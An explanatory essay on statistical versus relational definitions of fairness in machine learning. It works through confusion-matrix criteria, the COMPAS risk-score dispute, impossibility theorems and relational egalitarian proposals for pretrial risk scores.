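# Statistical and Relational Definitions of Fairness in Machine Learning

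## Two ways to define unfairness

Machine learning systems apply patterns learned from past cases to new ones. When their output helps decide who stays in jail, gets a job or is investigated, people ask whether the systems are fair. Most researchers who study this question define unfairness statistically, as a difference between groups in how often a system selects, flags or misjudges their members. A smaller school, drawing on political philosophy, defines it by how a system affects relations between groups, particularly whether it demeans some groups or keeps them in a lower position.

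Suppose police arrest a man, and before his bail hearing a model estimates his chance of rearrest. The model flags him as high risk, and the judge keeps him in jail. Suppose also that he would not have committed a new offence or been rearrested if he had gone home. What would make the flag unfair?

A wrong flag does not by itself make the model unfair to him. Every imperfect model gets some people wrong, and a risk score describes a class of similar people rather than one man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that if seven in ten people with a given score reoffend, the score may well be accurate even though this man would not have reoffended. (He could still complain that nobody can explain the score to him, or that a machine should not make such decisions, but neither complaint involves a comparison with anyone else.) To make the kind of objection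 that concerns both schools, he has to bring in a group he belongs to. Suppose he is Black. Under a statistical definition, the model is unfair if it makes this mistake more often with Black defendants than with white ones. Fairness under a relational definition depends on how such flags affect the standing of Black people, including whether they confirm a public image of Black men as dangerous and whether anyone has to answer to him for the decision.

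### Comparing rates

The statistical definitions that compare groups are based on the confusion matrix, a table that sorts a model's decisions by whether the model flagged the person and whether the predicted outcome occurred. In the hypothetical example below, the first number in each cell is for 100 people in group a, and the second is for 100 people in group b.

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur |
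|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positives: 35 / 14 | False positives: 15 / 6 |
| Not flagged | False negatives: 15 / 6 | True negatives: 35 / 74 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 50 percent in group a and 20 percent in group b. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for comparing such groups. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan (2023), reduces them to three families. Four definitions cover most of the debate. Each definition is an equation between conditional probabilities. For example, P(flagged | group a) is the probability that the model flags a member of group a.

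Demographic parity holds when the model flags every group at the same rate:

P(flagged | group a) = P(flagged | group b)

The model in the table fails this criterion, with 50 flags in group a and 20 in group b. Its defenders often assume that all groups have an equal claim to whatever is being allocated. But the equation does not include the outcome, so a decision maker can satisfy it in bad faith. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. The people it chose carelessly then do worse on the job, and their group acquires a bad track record.

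Error-rate parity brings the outcome in. It holds when every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate:

P(flagged | no outcome, group a) = P(flagged | no outcome, group b)

P(not flagged | outcome, group a) = P(not flagged | outcome, group b)

In the table, the false negative rate is 30 percent in both groups. The model misses 15 of the 50 people who have the outcome in group a and 6 of the 20 in group b. The false positive rate is 30 percent in group a, where the model flags 15 of the 50 people who do not have the outcome, and 7.5 percent in group b, where it flags 6 of 80. If the jailed man comes from group a, his statistical complaint is that people in his group who would have stayed out of trouble are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as such people in group b.

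Predictive parity turns the condition around and starts from the people whom the model flagged:

P(outcome | flagged, group a) = P(outcome | flagged, group b)

Here the model passes, because 35 of 50 flags in group a and 14 of 20 in group b are correct, 70 percent either way. Calibration within groups is the counterpart for models that give a graded score r between 0 and 1:

P(outcome | score r, group a) = P(outcome | score r, group b) = r

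If scores are calibrated, a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance of the outcome, whichever group the person belongs to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Hedden holds that calibration is the only one of these statistical measures that fairness requires. He argues that without it, the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups.

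So the same model is fair by predictive parity and unfair by error-rate parity. Any imperfect model will fail at least one of these criteria when base rates differ. This result is central to the dispute over the COMPAS risk score.

Critics of error-rate parity add that, with unequal base rates, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, and that equalizing them makes the predictor worse for somebody. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan answer that unequal error rates still show who bears the burden of mistakes, and that measuring and reporting them gives decision makers a reason to collect better data. If nothing improves the rates for the worse-off group, they add, one may doubt whether machine learning should be used for that decision. Calibration often requires no extra work from a developer. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model to predict income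 from US census data for three states, and its scores came out close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups without any special effort. Ordinary training tends to have this effect whenever group membership can be inferred from the data. A vendor who reports that a product is calibrated may therefore be reporting little more than that it was trained competently.

Two other definitions do not use group rates. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires that similar people get similar treatment. For any two people x and y, the distance M between the model's outputs may not exceed the distance m between the people, so M(f(x), f(y)) ≤ m(x, y). Whoever chooses m decides which differences between people count. Counterfactual fairness, from Kusner and colleagues, requires that a person would have had the same chance of each result had the protected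 trait differed: P(result if in group a | person x, group a) = P(result if in group b | person x, group a). Applying it requires a causal model of what else about the person would have changed, and critics doubt that a trait with as much social meaning as race can be treated as a separate cause in such a model.

Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, restate both of these formulas. Their one objection to the whole family is that a system passes if it treats everybody equally badly. They construct a mathematical model of a hiring market in which a firm offers a candidate low wages only because it believes that other firms will do the same. The firm need not dislike the candidate, who may be as skilled as better-paid people. This arrangement still satisfies the statistical, individual and counterfactual definitions.

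### Asking about standing

The objection comes from a dispute among philosophers over the purpose of equality. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) attacked luck egalitarianism, then one of the dominant theories. Arneson (1999), one of the theorists she criticised, describes its aim as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. Anderson thought this had little to do with what egalitarian movements had fought for. Those movements opposed social orders that ranked people by worth and allowed the higher ranks to exclude, command and despise the lower. She concluded that the aim of equality is "to end oppression, which by definition is socially imposed".

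She called luck egalitarianism a distributive theory, in which two people are equal when they have equal amounts of some good, such as income, opportunity or welfare. In her own relational theory, two people are equal when each accepts a duty to justify their conduct to the other by principles the other can accept, and when neither has to grovel to get a share. Distribution still matters because the pattern of wealth can support or wreck this relationship, which is her fundamental concern.

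Anderson's examples in *Durable Social Hierarchies*, an undated essay for the Social Science Research Council, show how much the two theories can differ. Racially segregated schools would have been unequal even with identical funding, because the point of segregation was to mark Black people as untouchable. Women would still object to a boss who made unwelcome sexual advances to every employee, even though a comparison of rates would show no difference between the sexes.

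In her later *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society*, Anderson (2024) defines social hierarchy as a durable inequality between groups that laws, norms and habits sustain, and she divides it into types. In a hierarchy of esteem, people honour one group and hold another in contempt. Stereotypes that a group is incompetent invite ridicule and paternalism, while stereotypes that it is dangerous support distrust and intensive policing. In a hierarchy of standing, people give less weight to the lower group's interests when they make decisions. Her examples include police who forgive the serious infractions of the rich and ticket the poor to raise revenue. In a hierarchy of power, which she also calls domination, superiors can command, restrict or harm inferiors without having to answer to them. Domination does not require a single master, since property owners, police officers and shelter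 officials may each impose a modest constraint on homeless people and together dominate them. The types usually coincide, though a woman who married into wealth under patriarchal law could enjoy esteem and standing but remain powerless against her husband.

Labeling the jailed man "high risk" may feed a stereotype about his group, and if he cannot contest the score, he is subject to the power of officials who do not have to answer to him. The number of wrong flags officials will tolerate among people like him shows how much they value his liberty, and so reflects his standing. A false positive rate measures something close to this tolerance, so the two schools can sometimes use the same evidence.

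A defender of distributive equality can reply that respect and power are goods too, and should be shared equally. Iris Marion Young had already rejected this view in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She argued that talking about respect and power as things to distribute treats them as static possessions, when they arise from social relations and processes. In a passage quoted in the chapter *Rights as property*, she wrote that rights are "relationships, not things", because they are rules about what people may do to one another. A judge's power over a defendant is also better described as a relationship than as a larger share of some good.

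Young also pointed to complaints of injustice that redistributing goods would not resolve. Residents of a rural Massachusetts town objected that state law gave them no option to refuse a hazardous waste plant. Clerical workers objected to typing numbers all day at a monitored speed, and would have objected even if they were well paid. Black critics of television objected that it cast Black people as criminals, maids and hustlers. Young still thought distribution mattered, and considered providing basic goods to people in severe need the first task of justice, but she objected to theories that reduce justice to distribution.

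The relational view also has the advantage of explaining the choice of groups. The equations above apply equally to left-handed and right-handed people and to Black and white people. Yet *Relative notions of fairness*, the textbook chapter that follows *Classification*, treats an employer's refusal to hire left-handers as merely arbitrary, unless handedness comes to determine people's position across society. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan thus rely on something like Anderson's social hierarchy to choose which groups to compare before they compute any rates.

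The relational definition has difficulty with arbitrary discrimination that follows no social hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lender whose training data include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted, so the lender's model learns to reject Jamilas. If the name is not a proxy for race, no hierarchy places Jamilas beneath other people, and Anderson accepts that such idiosyncratic discrimination is irrelevant to equality even when it is unjustified. A luck egalitarian can readily object that Jamila lost a loan through bad luck she did nothing to deserve. A relational egalitarian has to call it some other kind of wrong, perhaps carelessness. That answer seems tolerable for one lender, but weaker if every lender buys the same model and Jamila cannot borrow anywhere.

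Relational equality is also difficult to measure. Fish and Stark concede that it does not translate easily into a formal definition, and they formalise only its most blatant violations.

### Harms of allocation and of representation

Machine learning researchers took up a related distinction that Kate Crawford, a cofounder of the AI Now Institute, drew in *The Trouble with Bias*, her keynote at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds resources or opportunities from a group, as when a lender's model denies mortgages to the group's members. Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces a group's subordination by the way it depicts or classifies its members. According to Packt Hub's notes on the lecture, Crawford described allocation as a decision at a definite moment, which makes it easy to count. Representation affects attitudes and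 beliefs slowly and is hard to measure, and she saw it as the root of allocative harms.

One of her examples, according to Gizmodo's report of the lecture, was Google's image search, which in 2015 showed almost only men in results for "CEO". Nobody lost a job because of those results, so a theory that counts only the loss of goods as unfair has trouble explaining what was wrong with them. Kong (2025) makes this argument at length in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, in support of a framework that combines distributive and relational equality. However, the two harms do not correspond exactly to the two schools. A model that refuses loans to a group causes allocative harm, but if it does so because the lender gives that group's interests less weight, Kong also counts this as a relational wrong.

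### What unfairness is, how to detect it and what to do about it

People who argue about fairness often treat these questions as one. A researcher who reports unequal false positive rates may mean any of three claims, none of which implies the others: that the inequality is itself the unfairness, that it is a sign of unfairness, or that somebody should equalise the rates.

Philosophers disagree about whether the measures constitute unfairness or only suggest it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hedden treats calibration as a condition that any fair score must meet. Deborah Hellman claims less for her preferred measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She thinks fairness means giving the harm of each kind of mistake the same weight for Black defendants as for white defendants. A difference in this ratio between the two groups is a reason to suspect that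 someone has weighed those harms unequally, but a difference in base rates alone can also produce it.

A relational egalitarian can also treat the numbers as Hellman does. Someone who thinks the flag on the jailed man is unfair because it helps keep Black people under unaccountable suspicion has good reason to ask for the false positive rates, since a fourfold gap would be strong evidence. The same person could still object if the rates were equal but defendants had no way to challenge their scores.

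An official could equalise the false positive rates in the table by wrongly flagging 18 more people in group b, which would raise that group's rate to 24 in 80, or 30 percent. The false positive equation would then hold, but nobody in group a would be better off. Officials could instead collect better data, move the threshold for a flag or withdraw the model. They could also change what happens to people who are flagged. Some scholars in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey observe that a higher false positive rate among Black defendants would no longer seem unfair to them if a flag led to useful services instead of jail.

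## The COMPAS dispute and the statistical definitions

Much of the argument over these definitions began in Broward County, Florida. Defendants booked into the county jail usually answer a questionnaire, and a program called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) turns the answers into risk scores. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica, reported that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that sold the program, denied this. Both sides used the same records, and the figures they cited can all be true at once.

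### The Broward County data

According to ProPublica, Northpointe derives its scores from 137 questions, answered either by defendants or from criminal records. The questions cover prior arrests, crime among friends and family, work, housing, drug use and personality, but not race. The company gave ProPublica an outline of its formula but kept the exact calculation secret, so the reporters had to compare the scores with later arrests.

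ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong. Each defendant had separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new offence, of a violent offence and of failing to appear in court. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as flags because, according to Northpointe's own guide, both attract more interest from supervision agencies. It counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, excluding traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date.

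The reporters had two full years of records for 7,214 defendants. Their counts for the two largest racial groups give these figures for the general recidivism score:

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
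| Share of flagged people rearrested | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants whom police did not rearrest, and to 349 of the 1,488 white ones. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone whom police later rearrested, was much more common among white defendants. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of rearrest, the false positive rate was 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. In a regression that controlled for prior offences, age, sex, the charge and later rearrest, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score.

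*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced a flaw in the data to how the reporters assembled it. They kept some rearrested people whom their own two-year rule should have excluded, so the rearrest rates in the table are too high. The false positive rates barely change, because they are computed only among people who were not rearrested. The bottom row is affected more, because the extra rearrested people make flags look more accurate than they were.

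### Northpointe's reply

Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, responding for Northpointe, argued that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. They tested COMPAS for predictive parity, and it performed well, as the bottom row of the table suggests. Among flagged defendants, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were rearrested, and ProPublica had published both numbers. In a separate rejoinder, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found that each score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest for both races.

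Chouldechova (2017) ran all of these tests on the Broward data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, and it satisfied predictive parity when defendants were flagged for scores above a cut-off of 4 or higher. The error rates were unequal at every cut-off, including 7, which some of ProPublica's critics thought more suitable. They were also unequal among defendants with few prior offences and among those facing only misdemeanour charges.

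A judge who sees a score of 8 wants to know how likely the defendant is to be rearrested, and Northpointe could say that this likelihood was about the same for either race. But a defendant who would not have been rearrested wants to know how likely the program is to flag him anyway, and that depended heavily on race.

COMPAS also fails Northpointe's standard when the groups are men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended at roughly the same rate as men with a 5. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

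### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates did not come from some correctable slip in the way Northpointe built the score. Take a group of N people in which a share p has the outcome. The model flags all pN of them except those it misses, so the number of correct flags is pN × (1 - FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. Let PPV, for positive predictive value, be the share of flags that are correct. This is the quantity that predictive parity equalises. Every correct flag then comes with (1 - PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average, which gives the number of false positives:

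false positives = pN × (1 - FNR) × (1 - PPV)/PPV

To get the false positive rate, or FPR, divide this by the (1 - p)N people who do not have the outcome. N cancels:

FPR = p/(1 - p) × (1 - PPV)/PPV × (1 - FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor can differ between them. That factor depends only on the base rate, so if the groups' base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too.

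Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 percent and 20 percent, and a model has a PPV of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent in both.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (60% of those people) | 300 | 120 |
| All flags (60% of them correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
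| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

The formula gives the same results: 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 for group a, and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.1 for group b. If every flag added 30 days to a defendant's time in jail, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 12 extra days in group a and 3 in group b.

A developer could lower group a's false positive rate to 10 percent and keep the PPV at 60 percent only if the model missed 85 percent of the people in group a who have the outcome. Chouldechova calculated that the same adjustment in Broward County would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 percent to about 70 percent. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ a little, for instance by using different cut-offs for the two races. Even a small difference in PPV makes many more combinations of error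 rates possible.

Base rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates in Broward. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white ones, their false positive rate would have been 38 percent, according to the identity. The actual rate was 45 percent because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants whom police later rearrested than of the white defendants whom police later rearrested.

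Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about graded scores: no scoring method can meet three conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. The first condition is calibration within groups. The other two, called balance conditions, are that people who have the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not have it. The balance conditions correspond to equal false negative and false positive rates for flags.

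Suppose a calibrated score has the same average, x, for people with the outcome in two groups, and the same average, y, for people without it. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal its base rate p, so px + (1 - p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 - p)y = p(1 - x). If one group has a base rate of 50 percent, then y = 1 - x. If the other has a base rate of 20 percent, then 4y = 1 - x. Both equations can hold only if y = 0 and x = 1, which is perfect prediction.

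Even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to a judge who scores defendants by intuition. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions but do not guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it is possible by giving everybody the same score, though a judge cannot use that score to tell who is riskier.

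Researchers came to call these results the "impossibility of fairness", a phrase that Green (2022) criticizes in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. The phrase overstates the theorem, which shows that certain quantities cannot all be equal at once. The conclusion that fairness is impossible also depends on the moral claim that fairness requires all of them to be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that "any assignment of risk scores can in principle be subject to natural criticisms", but they did not recommend which criticism should prevail.

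### The case for a single standard

If fairness requires only one of the conflicting measures, the theorem presents no dilemma. Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and reject every measure based on the confusion matrix, including the predictive parity that Northpointe relied on. In their view, a court should estimate each defendant's risk as accurately as it can, using race or sex if that improves the estimate, and then apply one threshold to everybody. It should detain a defendant when

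risk of crime ≥ cost of detention / benefit of preventing a crime

The risk threshold for detention is 50 percent if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining somebody does harm, and 25 percent if it does four times as much.

A single threshold usually produces unequal error rates. Suppose a court detains everybody with an estimated risk above 25 percent, and most harmless people in one group have a risk near 5 percent, while many in another group are near 30. The second group will have a much higher false positive rate. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Discrimination shows at the margin, for example when a court detains a Black defendant with a 20 percent risk and releases a white defendant with the same risk. Error rates also include people far above or below the threshold, so they reflect the distribution of risk in each group as well as the court's standard.

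Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of rearrest for a violent offence in the Broward data, where the rate was 21 percent for Black defendants and 12 percent for white ones. Starting from a common threshold of 25 percent, they found that the optimal way to equalise false positive rates was to raise the threshold to 31 percent for Black defendants and lower it to 17 percent for white ones. (The 2018 text reverses these two figures, but only this order fits its argument.) The court would then jail some white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it and release some Black defendants above the 25 percent line. Since most victims of violent crime know their attacker, Black communities would suffer most of the crime that followed from these releases.

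Corbett-Davies and Goel also answer Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's argument that unequal error rates prompt officials to collect better data. The Broward predictions were no less informative about Black defendants than about white defendants. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the model ranked the first as riskier 76 percent of the time when both were Black and 75 percent when both were white. Corbett-Davies and Goel could also equalise the false positive rates by making the model worse. They merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave them all the average score, until the ranking was right only 57 percent of the time, little better than chance. A court using those scores would then detain Black defendants largely by luck, rather than detaining the most dangerous.

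In another of their examples, prosecutors start charging Black people with minor drug offences. The new defendants are low risk and are released before trial, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls even though the prosecutors have made Black people's lives worse. This seems to me their strongest objection to using the false positive rate to measure how well a group is doing, though it does not show that the rate is useless as a clue.

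Using a single threshold assumes that a mistake harms everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that if detention did more damage to Black defendants than to white ones, a court might have grounds for separate thresholds. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the paper with three new coauthors, still holds that imposing formal definitions can harm the groups they are supposed to protect.

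Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses a thought experiment to try to rule out every measure except calibration within groups. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

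| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |

The predictor fails demographic parity, error-rate parity and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. Yet it ignores which room a person is in and uses the best available evidence, so Hedden thinks nobody in room B can complain of unfair treatment. If a perfectly fair predictor can fail a test, passing that test is not necessary for fairness. The example does not rule out calibration as a necessary condition, because a score of 0.75 would mean a 75 percent chance of heads in either room.

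A lender that wants to discriminate can easily satisfy calibration. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by zip code and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants within each zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, but the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

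Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, also defends a single formal criterion, but chooses equal predictive values. He worries that if regulators accept several incompatible measures, companies will go "fairness shopping" and report whichever suits their business. His main argument is that a court should measure the risk of error by the share of flags that are wrong, because it knows whom the program flagged. The false positive rate covers only people who will not reoffend, and the court does not know who they are.

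Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows that he has no bomb. For this passenger, the false positive rate is the chance that security will wrongly pick him out. The officers do not know that he has no bomb, and Hinsch denies that they must always act on what other people have reason to believe about themselves. In his view, unequal error rates do not make the procedure discriminatory, but they can still matter for distributive justice, which also requires that the burdens on each person be proportionate.

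In Hedden's coin example, predictions of heads are correct 75 percent of the time in room A and 60 percent in room B, so a predictor that Hedden considers perfectly fair would fail Hinsch's criterion. Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection also applies, since predictive values shift with the distribution of risk just as error rates do. Hinsch's measure also does not account for anything that happens before a person is flagged, including how often the model flags each group. In the worked example above, 40 percent of flags are wrong in both groups, but the model wrongly flags 20 percent of everyone in group a and 8 percent of everyone in group b.

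### The case for error rates

Deborah Hellman's defence of error rates survives most of these objections because she treats an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives only as grounds for suspicion. In Broward County, COMPAS produced about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants (805 to 532), but only about three for every four among white defendants (349 to 461). This difference could arise if officials cared less about the liberty of Black defendants, but it could also result from unequal base rates. The imbalance is a good reason to ask Northpointe for the calculation it kept secret.

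Hedden can accept all of this, since he allows that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness. Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi disagree with him more directly in *People Are Not Coins* (2022). They point out that the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas most predictions about people rely on data about other people who resemble them. They consider this difference morally important, so fairness may require a measure for defendants even if it does not require it for coins.

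Hedden partly answers this with a second version of the example, in which he takes real people and any calibrated prediction about them, such as a recidivism score, and assigns them to the rooms at random. The score may now depend on data about others, but it still seems fair between the rooms. Hedden concedes that the rooms still differ from race, because they have no history and do not influence what their members are like, whereas race affects people's lives long before they reach a court. He replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. This reply works against a criterion meant for every possible grouping, but not against philosophers such as Lazar and Stone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that background injustice can give us reasons, which would not exist in every possible world, to care about a model's unequal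 performance.

Grant's account of "evidentiary unfairness", also described in the encyclopedia, shows how such a reason might arise. Poor people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would stay out of trouble have difficulty showing it. In Hedden's terms, their coins have labels close to 0.5 because the questionnaire contains no questions that would distinguish them from their neighbours. If a group ended up in room B for that reason, its higher error rates would seem much more like grounds for a grievance.

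Another problem with calibration is that people belong to many groups at once. Hu argues that a score calibrated for Black and white people will not be calibrated for every other group they belong to, unless it is perfectly accurate. She concludes that the meaning of such a score depends on which group a person belongs to. For example, a COMPAS score of 7 means something different for women than for men.

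Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, argue that the right measure of fairness depends on what justifies treating people unequally. People who are equal in that respect should have the same prospects, whatever their group. They adapt an example in which a teacher grades 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. In each group, two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct, so the teacher passes Hinsch's test. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhist students who wrote A papers get an A, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslim students who wrote them. If the quality of the paper is what justifies the grade, students with equally good papers should have the same chance of an A, which requires error-rate parity.

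Bail is harder because people disagree about what justifies detention. If the justification is that a defendant would in fact commit a crime, then defendants who would not should be equally likely to be jailed, and ProPublica's measure comes close to what fairness requires. If the justification is the evidence available to the court, then defendants with the same evidence against them should be treated the same, and Corbett-Davies and Goel's threshold looks better. Neither the theorem nor more data from Broward County can settle this disagreement.

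### Arrest as a record of crime

Every figure from Broward County depends on arrests, which are an incomplete record of crime. Police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI statistics cited by Chouldechova. Some people whom ProPublica counted as false positives may therefore have reoffended without getting caught. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police also arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offences, particularly minor ones such as drug use.

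A hypothetical example shows how this affects the measures. Two groups each have 1,000 people, 500 of whom reoffend. In each group, a model flags 500 people, 300 of whom reoffend, so it treats the groups identically. But police catch 80 percent of reoffenders in the first group and 40 percent in the second, whether or not the model flagged them, and never arrest an innocent person.

| | True figures, both groups | Recorded, heavily policed group | Recorded, lightly policed group |
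|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Predictive value of a flag | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 43% | 48% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |

An auditor who trusted the arrest records would conclude that the model was unfair to the lightly policed group, because that group's flags seem to be wrong more often. A developer who then calibrated the scores to arrests would give the heavily policed group an average score of 0.4 and the other group 0.2, though the groups reoffend equally often. The new scores would pass Hedden's test if the auditor checked them against arrests. Using a single threshold would not fix the problem, because the court would be comparing risks of arrest when it meant to compare risks of crime.

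The measured false negative rate is correct only because the example assumes that police are equally likely to catch flagged and unflagged reoffenders. If police watched flagged people more closely, this rate would be wrong too. Wrongful arrests would add another error, because flags on innocent people would be counted as correct. Demographic parity ignores the outcome, so bad arrest records cannot distort it.

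Developers often respond by predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias. But violent rearrest is rarer and harder to predict. ProPublica found that only about 20 percent of the people COMPAS flagged for violence were arrested for a violent offence within two years. The false positive rate was 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, so predicting violent arrests instead did not remove the gap.

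The theorem takes the base rates as given, so what one can conclude from it also depends on the quality of the records. If unequal policing creates the whole difference between two groups' rearrest rates, their true base rates are equal, and the three conditions need not conflict for actual offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the Broward figures reflect at least some real difference. They accept that past discrimination helped to cause it, but deny that this makes the risk estimates inaccurate or that changing the scores would lead to better policy. Green replies that the conflict seems inescapable only while reformers consider the decision in isolation, and that they could also reduce both the inequalities that produce different base rates and the harm that follows a high score.

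## Two relational proposals for pretrial risk scores

The measures in the Broward dispute give every wrongful flag equal weight. A relational egalitarian has reason to doubt that they should, because jail may lower the standing of some groups more than others. A court could then make the same share of mistakes about each group and still treat them unequally. Two papers from 2022 share this concern but recommend different changes. Marilyn Zhang, in *Affirmative Algorithms*, would lower the risk scores of Black defendants. Green, who criticised the phrase "impossibility of fairness", would mainly change what courts do with the scores.

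Neither of them defends pretrial detention. Zhang thinks abolishing it may well be the fairest option. But many courts use risk scores (49 of California's 58 counties did when she wrote), so she asks what the fairest score would be.

### Zhang's argument for lower scores

Zhang says that most popular statistical definitions equalise some form of accuracy between groups. She gives two reasons why equal accuracy can still result in unequal justice.

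She calls the first "concentrating injustice". A model can be equally accurate for two groups but make more of its damaging mistakes about one of them. COMPAS was about 60 percent accurate for both Black and white defendants, but its false positives disproportionately affected Black defendants. A false positive can deprive a defendant of his liberty, whereas a false negative may do him no harm. People can also suffer before the system makes any mistake about them. If a surveillance system wrongly marks Black people as criminals more often than others, Black people who know this may avoid places it monitors.

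Error-rate parity would remove this complaint but not the second, "compounding injustice", in which the same mistake does more damage to a group because of injustices it already suffers. Zhang argues that even if a model had error rates of 20 percent for both Black and white defendants, its false positives would do more harm to Black communities, because many majority-Black neighbourhoods already have very high incarceration rates. A family that loses a wage earner to jail can usually turn to relatives and neighbours, but this is harder when many of them are in jail too.

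Zhang uses Anderson's theory to explain why this extra harm is a matter of equality. On that theory, people can relate as equals only if they have certain basic capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do and be things. An equal citizen needs food, a basic education and a vote, but not, in Anderson's example, skill at cards. Anderson sorts the capabilities by three roles that people occupy, and Zhang considers how detention affects each.

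As human beings, people need safety and health. Jail exposes them to assault, disease and a higher risk of suicide, and it separates children from their parents. Zhang also cites research that found more mental illness among residents of neighbourhoods with high incarceration rates, even among those who had never been in jail.

People also need to be able to work and cooperate with others. Defendants in jail can lose their jobs and homes. They plead guilty almost three times as fast as released defendants, and the resulting convictions make it harder to find work later. When many adults move back and forth between a neighbourhood and prison, churches and local associations weaken, and residents lose the contacts who tell them about jobs.

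The last role is citizen. Defendants awaiting trial keep the right to vote, but many cannot get a registration form or an absentee ballot in jail. Detention also carries a stigma, even when no conviction follows. Zhang argues that jailing more Black defendants strengthens the public association of Blackness with crime, which counts against other Black people when they look for housing or work.

Much of this evidence concerns incarceration in general, including long prison sentences, while pretrial detention lasts between 5 and 200 days by Zhang's figures. The evidence shows convincingly that neighbourhoods where many people are jailed are worse off. It less directly supports the claim she needs, that one more detention does more harm in these neighbourhoods than in those where few people are jailed.

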